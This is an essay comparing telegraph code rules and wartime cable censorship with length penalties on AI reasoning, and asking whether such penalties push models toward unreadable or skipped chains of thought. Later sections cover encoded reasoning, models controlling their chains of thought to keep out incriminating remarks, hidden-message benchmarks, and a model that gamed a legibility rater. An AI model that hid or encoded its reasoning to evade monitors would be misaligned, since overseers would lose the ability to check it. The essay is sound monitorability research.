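In some existing codes, a sender could join two five-letter words with one vowel each, but the result had only two vowels and was charged as two words. Friedman wrote that many large codes contained an appreciable number of these one-vowel words. The British and Belgian delegations, however, examined real telegrams and found that very few code words had fewer than three vowels. These findings could both be right, because if one five-letter word in ten had a single vowel and senders paired words at random, only one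 pair in a hundred would have just two vowels. Clerks would still have had to check for such pairs in the thousands of telegrams that customers handed in near the end of the working day.

Delegates approved a Category B rate of two-thirds of the full rate by 40 votes to 9, with 6 abstentions. An inquiry had put the appropriate figure for one version of the Cortina plan at 66% outside Europe. The American firms would have broken even at 58%, so two-thirds was too high for them. Under Category B, a telegram with two words of address and five ten-letter words would be charged as 8 full-rate words instead of 7, even if the reduction covered the address, so such a firm would do better to stay in Category A.

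Under Category B, a five-letter code word could now be any string of letters. Compilers of a general code still can't have been able to fit the meaning of any two old code words into one new one, though some people predicted they would. A book like Bentley's has 900 million pairs of code words, and there are fewer than 12 million five-letter strings. A leading code expert, quoted in the Brussels article, expected codes to grow and to hold perhaps 33 to 50% more meaning.

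### The single system of the 1930s

The two categories came into force in October 1929, and Friedman expected the next conference to choose between them. That conference met in Madrid in 1932 and spent four months merging the telegraph and radio treaties. The American representatives were told they could vote on telegraph matters for the first time, including the disputed code rules and rates. Their government instructed them not to vote because it did not intend to sign the telegraph regulations, and they complied.

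ITU's *Telegraph Regulations (Revision of Cairo, 1938)* (1938) limits all code words to five letters. It drops the vowel test and lets compilers form words "in any way", except that they can't use the accented letter é. A telegram in code costs the full rate per word within the European system and six-tenths of the full rate outside it.

The new rate was much closer to the break-even point for the American firms. The telegram with two address words and five ten-letter code words would now cost as much as 7.2 full-rate words, up from 7 under the old rule.

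### The same message under each rule

Bentley's example UGVAYAHHEM OGYOZBISIJ joins four code words into two and replaces 14 words of plain English. Both ten-letter words have five vowels, so they satisfy Category A. The table shows how the bill for this message changed. It leaves out the address and assumes a full rate of 25 cents a word throughout, although real rates varied by route and year.

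| Rule | Calculation | Full-rate words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 14 words | 14 | $3.50 |
| 1903 | 2 words of ten letters | 2 | $0.50 |
| 1928, Category A | 2 words of ten letters | 2 | $0.50 |
| 1928, Category B, outside Europe | 4 × 2/3 | 2.67 | $0.67 |
| 1928, Category B, within Europe | 4 × 3/4 | 3 | $0.75 |
| 1938, outside Europe | 4 × 6/10 | 2.4 | $0.60 |
| 1938, within Europe | 4 × 1 | 4 | $1.00 |

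Outside Europe, the coded text costs 20% more under the 1938 rule than under the 1903 rule. The whole telegram may still be cheaper, because the reduced rate also applies to the address. With a two-word address, the old bill comes to 4 words, or $1.00, and the new one to 6 × 6/10 = 3.6 words, or 90 cents. In general, the 1938 rule is cheaper if the text has fewer than two ten-letter words for each word of the address, so it lowered costs for firms that sent short messages and raised them slightly for those that sent long ones.

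Within Europe, the same telegram's word count rises from 4 to 6. Code is still far cheaper than plain English, which would take 16 words with the address.

### What the rules did for an outsider

The officials had practical reasons for these rules. They wanted words that operators could send quickly and without mistakes, and they objected to customers who sent two code words for the price of one. The sources don't describe any conference that tried to make the meaning of a telegram clearer to the people handling it. In 1903, the regulations even defined code language as words "not forming intelligible phrases" in any of the languages approved for plain telegrams.

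The rules on the form of a word therefore did very little to help an outsider understand a message. When code words had to come from a dictionary, an English operator could recognise *maundering* and notice a wrong letter, but could not tell from the word that the ABC Code used it to report on a market. FORAB and EYYHOGORGT were harder to say than *maundering*, but no harder to understand without the book. An artificial word was clearer in one respect, since nobody would mistake it for plain English, as Frank Primrose's agent did with "buy".

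Some of the rules discouraged senders from using plain language in coded telegrams. In a plain telegram, "unsatisfactory" counted as one word because the limit was 15 letters per word. In a coded telegram, it counted as two words under Category A and three under Category B. A sender who had already put most of a message into code therefore had a reason to encode the rest.

Changing the unit of charge had a bigger effect on which wording was cheapest to send, but it did not always favor plain language. Once the rules allowed any five letters, "xtphg" became an ordinary code word and qualified for the reduced rate outside Europe. If anything, the change made individual words harder to read.

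It also reduced the savings from using code. Under the 1903 rule, coding a message word for word in paired five-letter words cut the bill in half. In 1938, word-for-word coding saved 40% outside Europe. Within Europe it saved nothing, because each code word cost as much as the plain word it replaced, and the firm still had to pay the clerk. Only phrases of two or more words were worth coding there. There are no figures on whether European firms sent more plain language as a result, but this is the only one of these changes that gave them a financial reason to.

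Charging by letters could also have made readable text cheaper. Friedman noticed that Category B had no rule against running plain words together and cutting them into groups of five. The last part of Bentley's message, "do not agree, prefer to resume buying", would look like this:

DONOT AGREE PREFE RTORE SUMEB UYING

That is six groups, which at two-thirds of the full rate cost as much as four words. Written normally, the same text is seven words at the full rate, so a sender without a codebook could have saved 43%. Codes were still cheaper, since AHHEM OGYOZ BISIJ takes only three groups, but anyone who reads English can work out the meaning of the six groups in a few seconds. Friedman asked whether some companies and governments would permit such groups while others resisted them.

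Outsiders got more help from rules that let an office require the sender of a coded telegram to produce the codebook. Category A and the 1938 regulations both included such a rule. The 1938 version covered telegrams sent at the reduced rate and exempted governments. Its main purpose was probably to check that the sender was entitled to that rate, but a clerk who had the book could also look up what the message meant.

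The ITU's 1938 regulations treated one code as plain language because its key was public. Telegrams to or from China could consist entirely of four-figure groups from the Chinese administration's official telegraph dictionary. Without the dictionary, the groups were as unreadable as any commercial code, but every telegraph office could find out what they meant.

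## What did governments that wanted to read telegrams do?

Censors and intelligence services, unlike the officials who wrote the international rules, wanted to know what code words meant. This makes them the closest match in telegraph history to the people who supervise AI models by reading their reasoning.

The St Petersburg convention of 1875, reprinted in the Bulletin mensuel's *Convention télégraphique internationale et règlement de service*, committed governments in peacetime to let anyone send international telegrams and to protect the secrecy of what people sent. But Article 6 let each government refuse private telegrams in secret language, as long as it still let them pass between two other countries. In an emergency, Article 8 let a government suspend any class of international telegram, including those in transit, for as long as it thought necessary.

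### Plain language only

Britain and its empire stopped accepting commercial code when war began in 1914. On 4 August, just before Britain entered the war, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Censorship of Cable Messages* (1914) that all cables into or out of New Zealand had to be in plain English or French. Only the British Government and the Admiralty could still use code.

Five weeks later, an MP named Needham asked whether the ban was holding up the recovery of trade. According to Hansard (1914), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister, Hobhouse, replied that a commercial code might "conceal a message that does not appear on the face of the words". Needham suggested harsh penalties for abuse, including death for treason. Hobhouse answered that the harm might already have been done by the time the sender was punished. The military wanted to understand a message before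 it left the country.

The United States imposed similar limits on some routes when it joined the war. *United States Censorship* (New Zealand Times, April 1917) reported that cables to Hawaii and the Philippines had to be in plain English. Senders to Hawaii also had to write numbers as words.

### The approved codebooks

Britain's complete ban lasted only a few months. By late November the government allowed four public codes, and by 18 December it allowed seven. The American ambassador in London, Page (1914), in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, sent Washington the rules, under which a coded telegram went through these steps:

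1. The sender wrote the name of the code on the form and paid an extra sixpence.
2. If the message was in a private or unrecognised code, staff stopped it before it reached the censors.
3. Otherwise, staff working for the Post Office decoded it. A sender who handed in a translation could speed this up.
4. The censors read the decoded text and stopped anything that they would have stopped in plain English.

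This applied only outside the European telegraph system, and even there the government refused code for many places, including Argentina and Brazil.

Other governments drew up similar lists. The American rules of July 1917, in the State Department's *Cable Censorship Regulations No. 6* (1917), allowed ten codes. *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, from September 1939, days after the Second World War began, reports a French list of eight. New Zealand's list of January 1940, in Papers Past's *Overseas Telegrams*, had four. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a thesis on the US Office of Censorship, gives the nine codes that the office allowed in January 1942.

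| Government and date | Codes allowed | ABC Code | Bentley's Complete Phrase Code | Acme code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, December 1914 | 7 | 5th edition | yes | not yet published |
| United States, July 1917 | 10 | 5th edition | yes | not yet published |
| France, September 1939 | 8 | 6th edition | yes | yes |
| New Zealand, January 1940 | 4 | 6th edition | yes | no |
| United States, January 1942 | 9 | 6th edition | yes | yes |

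The Acme code of 1923 was one of the few codes that Allied governments permitted in the Second World War, though not every Allied government accepted it. An American firm using it in 1942 had to begin each message with the symbol ACME, while users of Bentley's main code wrote BENCOM.

### Having the book

A ban on code is a rule about how a telegram looks, much like the conference rules about syllables and vowels. The French censors of 1939 cared instead about whether they could read it. According to Bullitt, they would not forward any cable they could not decipher, but they offered to add one or two more codes in common American use if someone gave them "complete keys". A code word's appearance made no difference, since a censor with Bentley's book could look up UGVAY, which is gibberish without it.

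A censor with the right codebook might still be unable to read a telegram, because the sender could build a private code on top of the public one. Bentley's book, for example, included blank code words beside which a firm could write its own meanings, and a censor's copy would not have shown those meanings. Both the British and the New Zealand rules banned such additions.

They also banned sending the numbers of phrases instead of the code words, probably because numbers were so easy to disguise. Suppose two firms share a copy of the ABC Code, which has about 25,000 numbered sentences, and agree on a secret number to add to the number of each sentence they send. A censor who looks up the result finds a sentence that makes sense but isn't the one the sender meant. If the message is a single sentence, it could be any of the 25,000. If it has several, a codebreaker can try one secret number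 after another until the sentences make sense together, but this is slow work for a clerk with a pile of telegrams to check. It doesn't work at all against a one-time pad like Frank Miller's, which uses a new random number each time.

Firms could also disguise a message this way and still send ordinary code words, as the railway workers' code did. New Zealand's censors therefore required every message to decode into something with "a meaning clear to the censor". They made senders supply a full translation and use only one code per telegram. Under these rules, censors would catch most longer messages with a secret number added, since the decoded sentences would be unlikely to fit together, but they would not catch every private arrangement. In a November 1914 debate recorded in Hansard, one MP pointed out that two correspondents could change the meaning of a code word by moving it elsewhere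 in the message. The government's spokesman, Captain Norton, replied only that the minister had gone into the whole question thoroughly.

In peacetime, senders also saved words by leaving out whatever the recipient already knew. The American rules of 1917 made them put much of this back. A message about a shipment had to come with the name of the ship and, as a general rule, mention the commodity. Senders could not use unrelated numbers, or code words that stood for them. The rules banned private codes and, separately, any cablegram "obscure and not understandable to the censor", which could include one written in plain English.

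The same rules made an exception for banks. A bank that sent money by cable included a test word to prove that the order was genuine, and its system for choosing the word had to stay secret. The censor did not require the bank to disclose the system if someone there swore that the test word had no other use.

British firms wanted something similar for their private codes. Some offered to pay the whole cost of a government censor to supervise them, according to a question in the November debate. Norton said the military authorities were "strongly opposed" to admitting private codes, but gave no reason. A censor could buy Bentley's book from a shop and be fairly sure it matched the sender's copy. With a private book, the censor would have had only the firm's word that it was complete and that the firm had no other. Each new book would also have meant more work for the decoding staff.

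New Zealand regulations of March 1918 made it an offence to send a secret code telegram from the country, according to *Code Telegrams* in Papers Past.

### Reading without asking

Intelligence services wanted to read telegrams without the sender knowing, so they could not ask the sender to name the code or hand in a translation. They first needed a copy of the telegram. Britain was well placed to get copies because a large share of the world's international messages passed through Britain or its colonies. Bellovin writes that the Official Secrets Act of 1920 required cable companies to give the government copies of all international telegrams.

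An American cable executive tried to reassure the US Senate that nobody in British naval intelligence had handled any of the telegrams. He said the Admiralty took them away in sealed bags, kept them overnight in a storehouse and returned them in the morning. Bellovin quotes a historian who wondered whether the executive was remarkably naive or remarkably deceitful.

The American government had done much the same during the First World War. According to a Defense Department history, wartime censorship laws gave the State Department access to every message the commercial telegraph and cable companies carried. In February 1918 an official there sent two suspicious telegrams to Herbert Yardley, who ran the army's codebreaking bureau, and asked him to find out what they meant. In the Second World War, the army's codebreakers had a Commercial Code Unit. Bellovin writes that its work gave the government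 information about trade, travel and economic conditions in other countries.

A copy of a telegram in a public code was nearly as useful to these services as one in plain English. They might have to try several books, but the right one was on sale. With a private code, they had to reconstruct the book or find the key. Colonel Givierge, who headed the French army's code section, wrote in an article in the War Department collection that someone who holds the official key *decodes* a message, while a specialist who has to discover the key *decrypts* it.

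Givierge's account of 1914 shows that decrypting was much less dependable. French specialists found the first key to the German army's radio messages on 1 October. On the 17th the messages became unreadable again, and by the 21st French headquarters was sending out a new key. The French were never sure they could read the next day's messages, though this was a military cipher, which the Germans could change far more easily than a firm could replace a codebook.

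Codebreakers could solve private codebooks with the same kind of work, though it could take a long time. Larsen (2016) concludes that British intelligence finished solving the American government's diplomatic codebooks between October 1915 and January 1916, more than a year into the war. Other historians had dated this to the start of the war or soon after. Bellovin reports an expert view that well before the middle of the twentieth century, codebooks could no longer protect messages from a sophisticated enemy, and that commercial codebooks gave no protection even when combined with a cipher. A private codebook or an added cipher would therefore defeat a censor who had an hour and a collection of published codebooks, but perhaps not a codebreaking bureau that had months of messages to study.

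### Ordinary sentences with private meanings

Even if a government banned code or kept copies of codebooks, people could still agree on private meanings for ordinary sentences. American reporters did this during the war with Spain in 1898, using what a 1900 newspaper article, reprinted in *resources*, calls a "blind code". A reporter in Cuba might wire "Send me $250", and the editor would know that the American fleet had begun to bombard Havana. A rival paper, whose expensive codebook had nothing suitable, tried loudly to draw the censor's attention to the trick. According to the article, the reporter with the homemade code still got the news through every time.

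Censors in the Second World War banned anything that might carry a hidden meaning. McDaniel describes a 1943 ban on cabling flower orders between the United States and Europe, because the type, number or colour of the flowers could be a message. Stock holiday greetings needed special permission. In the mail, censors prohibited international chess games, students' grades and knitting instructions. The Office of Censorship tried to cover every means of communication, including carrier pigeons, in its *U. S. Censorship Regulations* (1943).

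Cable censors could also paraphrase a message, which keeps its ordinary meaning but may destroy a code that depends on the exact words. A censor could have changed "Send me $250" to "Please wire $250" without knowing that it was a code.

Some people who used such codes were caught, though not always through close reading. Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, went to prison for wartime letters in which dolls stood for warships. She sent one of them, about a broken doll in a "Hula Grass skirt", to a wrong address in Buenos Aires. She had used a Seattle woman's name and address as the sender's, so the Argentine post office returned the letter to that woman, who had never seen it and took it to the FBI.

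### Results and costs

American officials judged their cable censorship "wholly successful" in protecting merchant ships. According to McDaniel, the government said that nobody had reported losing a ship through an intercepted communication during the entire war. McDaniel notes that this statement was cautious, and that officials would not have wanted to blame lost ships on poor censorship. It is also weak evidence, because a captain whose ship was torpedoed would rarely have known how the submarine found it. Censors could count only the evasions they caught, such as that of a man in Hawaii whom they fined $200 for disguising the date of his voyage in a cable.

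The costs to trade are a little clearer, at least for 1914. If a firm's code had halved the number of words in a message, a ban on code doubled the price of sending it. An MP complained in September that the South American cable companies had also abolished their cheap rates, so that some customers paid double for uncoded messages. A firm that lost both its code and the cheap rate would have paid four times as much as before the war.

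Allowing a few public codes removed most, but not all, of this expense. In November another MP said that the approved codes dated from before 1903 and cost merchants 25 to 40% more than newer ones, which let them send two code words for the price of one. Norton answered that one of the four used the newer kind of word, and that the government had chosen codes common in the countries British traders dealt with. Bentley's, designed for the 1903 rules, was on the list by December. The American list of 1917 still excluded the five-letter editions of two other codes.

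The fees were small by comparison. Sixpence was about half the price of sending one word across the Atlantic around 1900. New Zealand charged a shilling in 1940, partly to pay for its decoding staff. Delays may have mattered more to a merchant who needed to trade quickly, and Bullitt reported that the French were delaying more and more American cables written in unapproved codes.

McDaniel found little sign that American businesses protested against the cable rules of the Second World War or that many broke them. The approved list of 1942 included several of the best modern codes, so most firms could keep saving money while the censor read their messages. But in January 1940, New Zealand's exporters could not send code of any kind to Argentina, Chile, Egypt or Sweden, among other places, so they had to pay for every word of a plain-language message.

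## Does a token penalty create the same incentive?

A telegraph company charged for every word, whether or not the message achieved anything. Developers of reasoning models want answers that are right as well as short, so they can design a length penalty that makes no allowance for a short wrong answer. Here is one simple version:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the reward for one attempt at a problem.
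- "Accuracy" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- z compares the attempt's length with the lengths of all the correct attempts at the same problem. It is the attempt's length minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation, so an attempt of average length has z = 0.
- σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns z into a number between 0 and 1. Very short attempts come out near 0 and very long ones near 1.
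- α, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, sets how much length matters.

Suppose a model solves a problem twice, once in 2,000 tokens and once in 6,000. The mean is 4,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 2,000, so the short attempt has z = −1 and the long one has z = +1. With α = 0.4, the rewards are:

- short and right: 1 − 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.89
- long and right: 1 − 0.4 × 0.731 = 0.71
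- wrong, at any length: 0

If the long style is always right, it earns 0.71 every time. The short style earns 0.89 only when it is right, so it pays only if it is right more than about 79% of the time (0.708 ÷ 0.892). This treats z as fixed for each style, though in training it shifts with every new batch of attempts. A stronger penalty makes less reliable short answers worthwhile:

| α | Short and right | Long and right | Short style breaks even at |
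|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 95% right |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 90% right |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 79% right |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 53% right |

Mistakes could cost a telegraph customer far more than the telegram did, as Frank Primrose found, but the tariff didn't depend on them. Under this reward, a model whose code leads to a wrong answer immediately loses the whole reward. A new code would probably fail most often at the start, while the model was still bad at using it, but even then it would need to be right 79% of the time to be worth using.

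In another way, this penalty pushes harder than any tariff. A firm that had already cut its cable to two words had little left to save. But z depends only on how an attempt compares with others at the same problem. If every attempt becomes half as long, the mean and the standard deviation halve too, and every z stays the same. An attempt of 1,000 tokens then has the same advantage over one of 3,000 as the 2,000-token attempt had over the 6,000-token one. The reward for being shorter than usual never runs out, though at some point the shorter attempts start to fail. (Not every penalty works like this. Mistral's, for instance, applies only near a fixed limit.)

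The pressure to be brief also varies with the difficulty of the problem. With α = 0.4, a right answer always gets a reward above 0.6, and the rewards for two right answers can't differ by more than 0.4. Getting the answer right therefore matters more than being brief on hard problems. When the model always solves a problem, it can increase its reward only by using fewer tokens. Codebooks similarly saved the most money on routine business messages.

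The formula doesn't include readability. Saving a token by dropping "the" reduces the penalty as much as saving one by replacing a sentence with a code word. What the model learns depends on which savings are easiest to find and least likely to make its answer wrong.

### How much a token can hold

A token can carry more than enough information for a dense code. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A sender using a codebook of 100,000 words, such as the Acme code, chooses among 100,000 meanings, so each code word carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

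The same calculation works for a model. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post on whether models will stop reasoning in text and use only their internal numbers ("neuralese"), cites a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A token can therefore carry at most 16.6 bits.

A code word or token reaches that maximum only if all 100,000 choices are equally likely, which they never are in ordinary text. After "the United States of", nearly every reader expects "America", so the word adds almost no information. Codebooks had the same problem to a lesser degree. A grain dealer, for example, sent the code word for "we have sold" far more often than the one for a shipwreck.

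Perplexity measures how predictable a text is. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when predicting the next one. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average perplexity of 9.63 on ten long passages, measured with Llama-3-8B, a small open model. That is log₂(9.63), or about 3.3 bits per token, a fifth of the maximum.

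In principle, then, a writer could fit the same information into a fifth as many tokens, about the ratio the ABC Code achieved in its sample message. But the writer would have to use all the tokens equally often and in no predictable order. The result would look like random noise, with no redundancy for catching mistakes. Models can shorten a text in much milder ways before they approach that limit.

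### Reporting an answer and working it out

The product of 8,734 and 6,892 is 60,194,728. A merchant who had done the multiplication could have cabled the result as one ten-letter word, because five of Bentley's syllables can stand for any ten-figure number. A model can't save tokens this way while it is still multiplying, because it doesn't yet have a result to encode.

Coded telegrams reported thoughts that the sender had already finished, whereas a model does some of its thinking by writing reasoning tokens. According to *13 Arguments*, Qwen3-235B, an unusually deep open model, performs about 470 consecutive operations per token (94 layers with about five operations each). That allows about 2.8 million consecutive operations over 6,000 tokens, but only about 940,000 over 2,000. A code could fit the contents of the longer text into the shorter one, but it couldn't restore the missing operations.

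Tokens can help a model even when they have nothing to do with the problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, was told to answer immediately, without writing a chain of thought (CoT). It got 77% of a set of competition maths problems right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question as filler raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the model used the extra positions to do more calculation. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller or absent, and the filler lowered the score on one test of strategic scheming.

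If these positions are useful, a model that packed 23 tokens of working into one would lose 22 opportunities to calculate. The telegraph customer who sent *addagiduce* in place of 23 words had no such loss.

This argument doesn't apply to all of a chain of thought. Models restate the question, announce what they are about to do and recheck results they have already checked. Much of that is reporting, which a model can delete under a length penalty without needing to invent a code for it.

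A telegram's recipient also had only the words on the form, but a commenter on *13 Arguments* points out that a model's later reasoning steps can draw on its internal calculations at earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. These calculations can't form a long chain without going through the text, but they can carry details. A model could therefore write a plain word such as "so" and still have the intermediate result available at the next step. This reduces the need to pack everything into the text, and it also means that readable text can be incomplete.

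### Nobody compiles the codebook

A model has no compiler like William Mitchel to write its code in advance, so it has to find a code by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can only make a kind of text more likely after the model has written it. The model must therefore first use a token in a new sense, keep to that sense later in the same attempt, and still reach the right answer. It is much more likely to stumble on dropping "the", because people already do that in notes and headlines.

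The habits that models learn from human text are another obstacle. *13 Arguments* credits James Chua with the argument that natural language is a strong "local optimum" for reasoning, meaning that most small changes to it would make the reasoning worse. Developers would need a lot of training to teach a model anything else. The post uses this argument against a switch to wordless reasoning and treats drift within text as a separate worry, but the same habits should still make a model slower to invent a code.

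*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a direct attempt to produce such a code. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 7,500 maths problems and rewarded it for working that didn't look like maths or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the working from 0 (readable) to 1 (unreadable). It gave algebra with most of its vowels removed 0.41, the same score as a readable but useless remark about the weather.

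The model found three ways to respond, and none of them was a code:

- With the first version of the rating instructions, it learned to cheat. It wrote a long stretch of nonsense and then solved the problem in ordinary English.
- With stricter instructions, which told the rater to find the lines most like normal maths and judge those, it wrote strings such as "We using the have" that barely changed from one problem to the next. Its accuracy never came close to what it achieved with readable working.
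- With a weaker reward for unreadability, it went on writing normal maths. It raised its score a little, apparently by repeating the last line over and over.

The longest run went through about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens, ten times as long as the model had needed to learn to cheat.

The reward formulas help explain the second and third results. If the formatting is correct, they work out like this for fully readable and fully unreadable text:

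| Attempt | Reward in the second case | Reward in the third case |
|---|---|---|
| Readable working, right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unreadable working, wrong answer | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unreadable working, right answer | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In the second case, nonsense with a wrong answer got three times the reward of good maths, so it isn't surprising that the model ended up writing nonsense. The third case is more like the length penalty, because wrong answers got no reward. A useful code would have tripled the model's reward there, but the model didn't find one. A length penalty creates even less incentive to develop a code, since it doesn't reward unreadable text.

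The experimenter warns that these results deserve "a big grain of salt". The model was weak, the training run was small by commercial standards, and the experimenter didn't search thoroughly for better training settings. One commenter predicted that a model would have to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop unreadable reasoning that worked.

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested larger models too in *All Code, No Thought*, and supplied the codes themselves. They used instructions or extra training to get up to ten models to solve maths problems while reasoning in each of 28 "ciphers", their broad term for encrypted, translated or compressed text. Models could often translate a cipher accurately into English but solved far fewer problems when they had to reason in it. They did well with rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and is common on the internet. Even the best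 models of the time struggled with obscure ciphers, and results improved only slowly with extra training examples.

This weakens the telegraph analogy, because a clerk only had to translate into code, not think in it. A model that can translate a code but can't calculate in it would have to turn each line back into English before using it, and if it wrote that English down, the penalty would count those tokens too.

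A code could also develop gradually, as the meanings of words drift. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an OpenAI researcher says heavy reinforcement learning might pull reasoning away from readable English even without a length penalty, but thinks it unclear how much the odd word uses seen so far hamper monitoring. Under a length penalty, each small shift would still have to save tokens or at least do no harm. But if a developer trained the next model on the resulting text, that model would start a little further from human writing, and small shifts could add up over several generations.

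### Text that models read and people struggle with

The best evidence that models can handle something like a telegraph code comes from Zhu and colleagues. They asked models to compress documents for another model to read, whether or not people could follow the result. The instructions allowed any mixture of languages, symbols and emoji, and some versions asked for a "Babel-Telegraph". The researchers call the resulting text BabelTele.

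In the main example, a Chinese court judgment about a house sale becomes a page of English fragments, Chinese legal terms, arrows and a small picture of a house. The buyer is π, the developer is Δ1, the contract is K, and "π sued 2018-01-09(>3y)" gives the date of the lawsuit and the objection that it came too late.

At its best, BabelTele cut text to 27.9% of its original length while preserving 99.5% of the meaning, judged by how well models answered questions about the text. To test whether people could read it too, Zhu and colleagues paid university students to answer multiple-choice questions about ten passages. The students got fewer answers right with BabelTele than with the originals and found the task harder, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

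The text was also much denser. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 9.63 on the original passages to 176.6 on BabelTele, or from 3.3 to about 7.5 bits per token. That is still less than half of the 16.6-bit maximum. It also isn't enough to explain the shortening. Text that is 2.3 times as dense would need about 44% of the original tokens, so a version that takes up only 28% must also have left something out. (The two figures come from different tests, and some of the missing information may be mere choice of wording, so this is a rough comparison.)

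However, BabelTele is not a private code. The standard instructions require text that any language model can understand "without a codebook", and different models could read each other's versions. On 214 questions, Alibaba's Qwen kept 79% of its usual accuracy when reading text it had compressed itself, but 98% when reading text compressed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If Qwen had used a private code, it should have understood its own text best. GPT-5.4 also compressed text the least in a related test, which may be why its text was easier to read.

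Most of BabelTele's key is already public. American law students write π for the plaintiff, Δ for the defendant and K for a contract, so a student who also reads Chinese could probably make out much of the court judgment. A monitoring model can also interpret the symbols and the Chinese. A human overseer would find the text slow and irritating to read but could use another model to translate it, much as a censor could look up a code word in Bentley's book.

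BabelTele also shows that dense text can take a model longer to read. When given the original passages, DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning before answering a question. The average rose to 773 when GPT-5.4 had compressed the passages and to 2,493 when Kimi had. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of the extra reasoning made up for details lost in compression, since ordinary summaries often had a similar effect.

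Telegraph clerks decoded messages after transmission, so decoding added nothing to the telegraph bill. A model's written decoding would count toward its length penalty, so a code saves tokens only if the model can use it without writing out what it means. The model does have the advantage of both writing and reading the text, so nobody has to print a codebook or persuade a correspondent to buy one.

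In these tests, a model compressed documents that were already finished, so BabelTele is more like a telegram than like reasoning. The resemblance is closest when models send each other messages. In one test, two copies of Gemini used BabelTele to communicate while working together on research tasks. They used 39% fewer tokens and achieved 96.6% of their normal score. When Gemini worked with GPT-5.4, the pair used 44% fewer tokens and achieved 99.7% of their normal score.

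Even there, readable text may do nearly as well. In a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8% of questions correctly with the original text, which took about 2,820 tokens per question. With BabelTele, it answered 62.5% correctly using 1,382 tokens, and with a plain English summary, 61.1% using 1,366 tokens. BabelTele's advantage over the summary was only 1.4 percentage points at that length, but its advantage over summaries grew when the researchers compressed texts more heavily.

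### Answering without writing

The reward formula counts the tokens a model writes, but not the computation it does inside its layers before writing each one. If a model can solve a problem internally, it can skip the written reasoning and keep nearly the whole reward, so it has no need for a code or shorthand.

Models are quickly getting better at doing tasks without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models this way on a range of tasks, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model got right half the time. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

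GPT-6 Astra is well above that trend. The follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra*, puts its figure at 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from eight minutes to an hour is plausible. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. Without these, their best fit was two and a half hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately estimated 30 minutes for maths alone.

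Under the reward formula, a length penalty favours skipping the reasoning only if the model is accurate enough without it. GPT-5.5 got 39% of the competition maths problems right without written reasoning. With α = 0.4, a model that was always right when it reasoned at length would earn more than 0.6 per attempt, so it would earn less by answering immediately with 39% accuracy. Astra's 77% is just below the 79% break-even point in the earlier example.

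The average also doesn't show how much reasoning a model could skip on individual problems. Astra's answers hardly varied when it repeated the test, so it probably gets most of that 77% right every time. On those problems, written reasoning would add length without improving accuracy, so a penalty would reward the model for leaving it out.

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, meaning the model before any reinforcement learning, has a lower perplexity. As models get better at predicting text through ordinary progress, they therefore also need written reasoning less. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect.

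The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also cites a report that Astra is a "looped" transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Looping would raise the number of consecutive operations per token, which was 470 in the Qwen example, so the model would need to do less of its reasoning in written tokens.

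Pachocki and colleagues also measured controllability, how well a model can deliberately shape its own chain of thought. A model would need some of this ability to keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning or to write them in code. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models had little such control, and that it declined with longer reasoning and more training after the base stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. The effect of further training therefore seems to depend on the method developers use.

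Neither measure shows that a model is hiding anything, and Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release tests of models, also reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. These trends don't depend on a length penalty, but a penalty would reward models for taking advantage of them.

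Comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra hints that skipping written reasoning is becoming easier as a response to a token penalty, more than reasoning in code is. When both models answered without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on one set of abstract puzzles and from 1% to 55% on a harder set. Scores barely changed on benchmarks for hidden messages, going from 74% to 75% for encoding and staying at 92% for decoding. These benchmarks are only an indirect measure of reasoning in code, since hiding a message is a different task.

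## What have length penalties done to reasoning in experiments?

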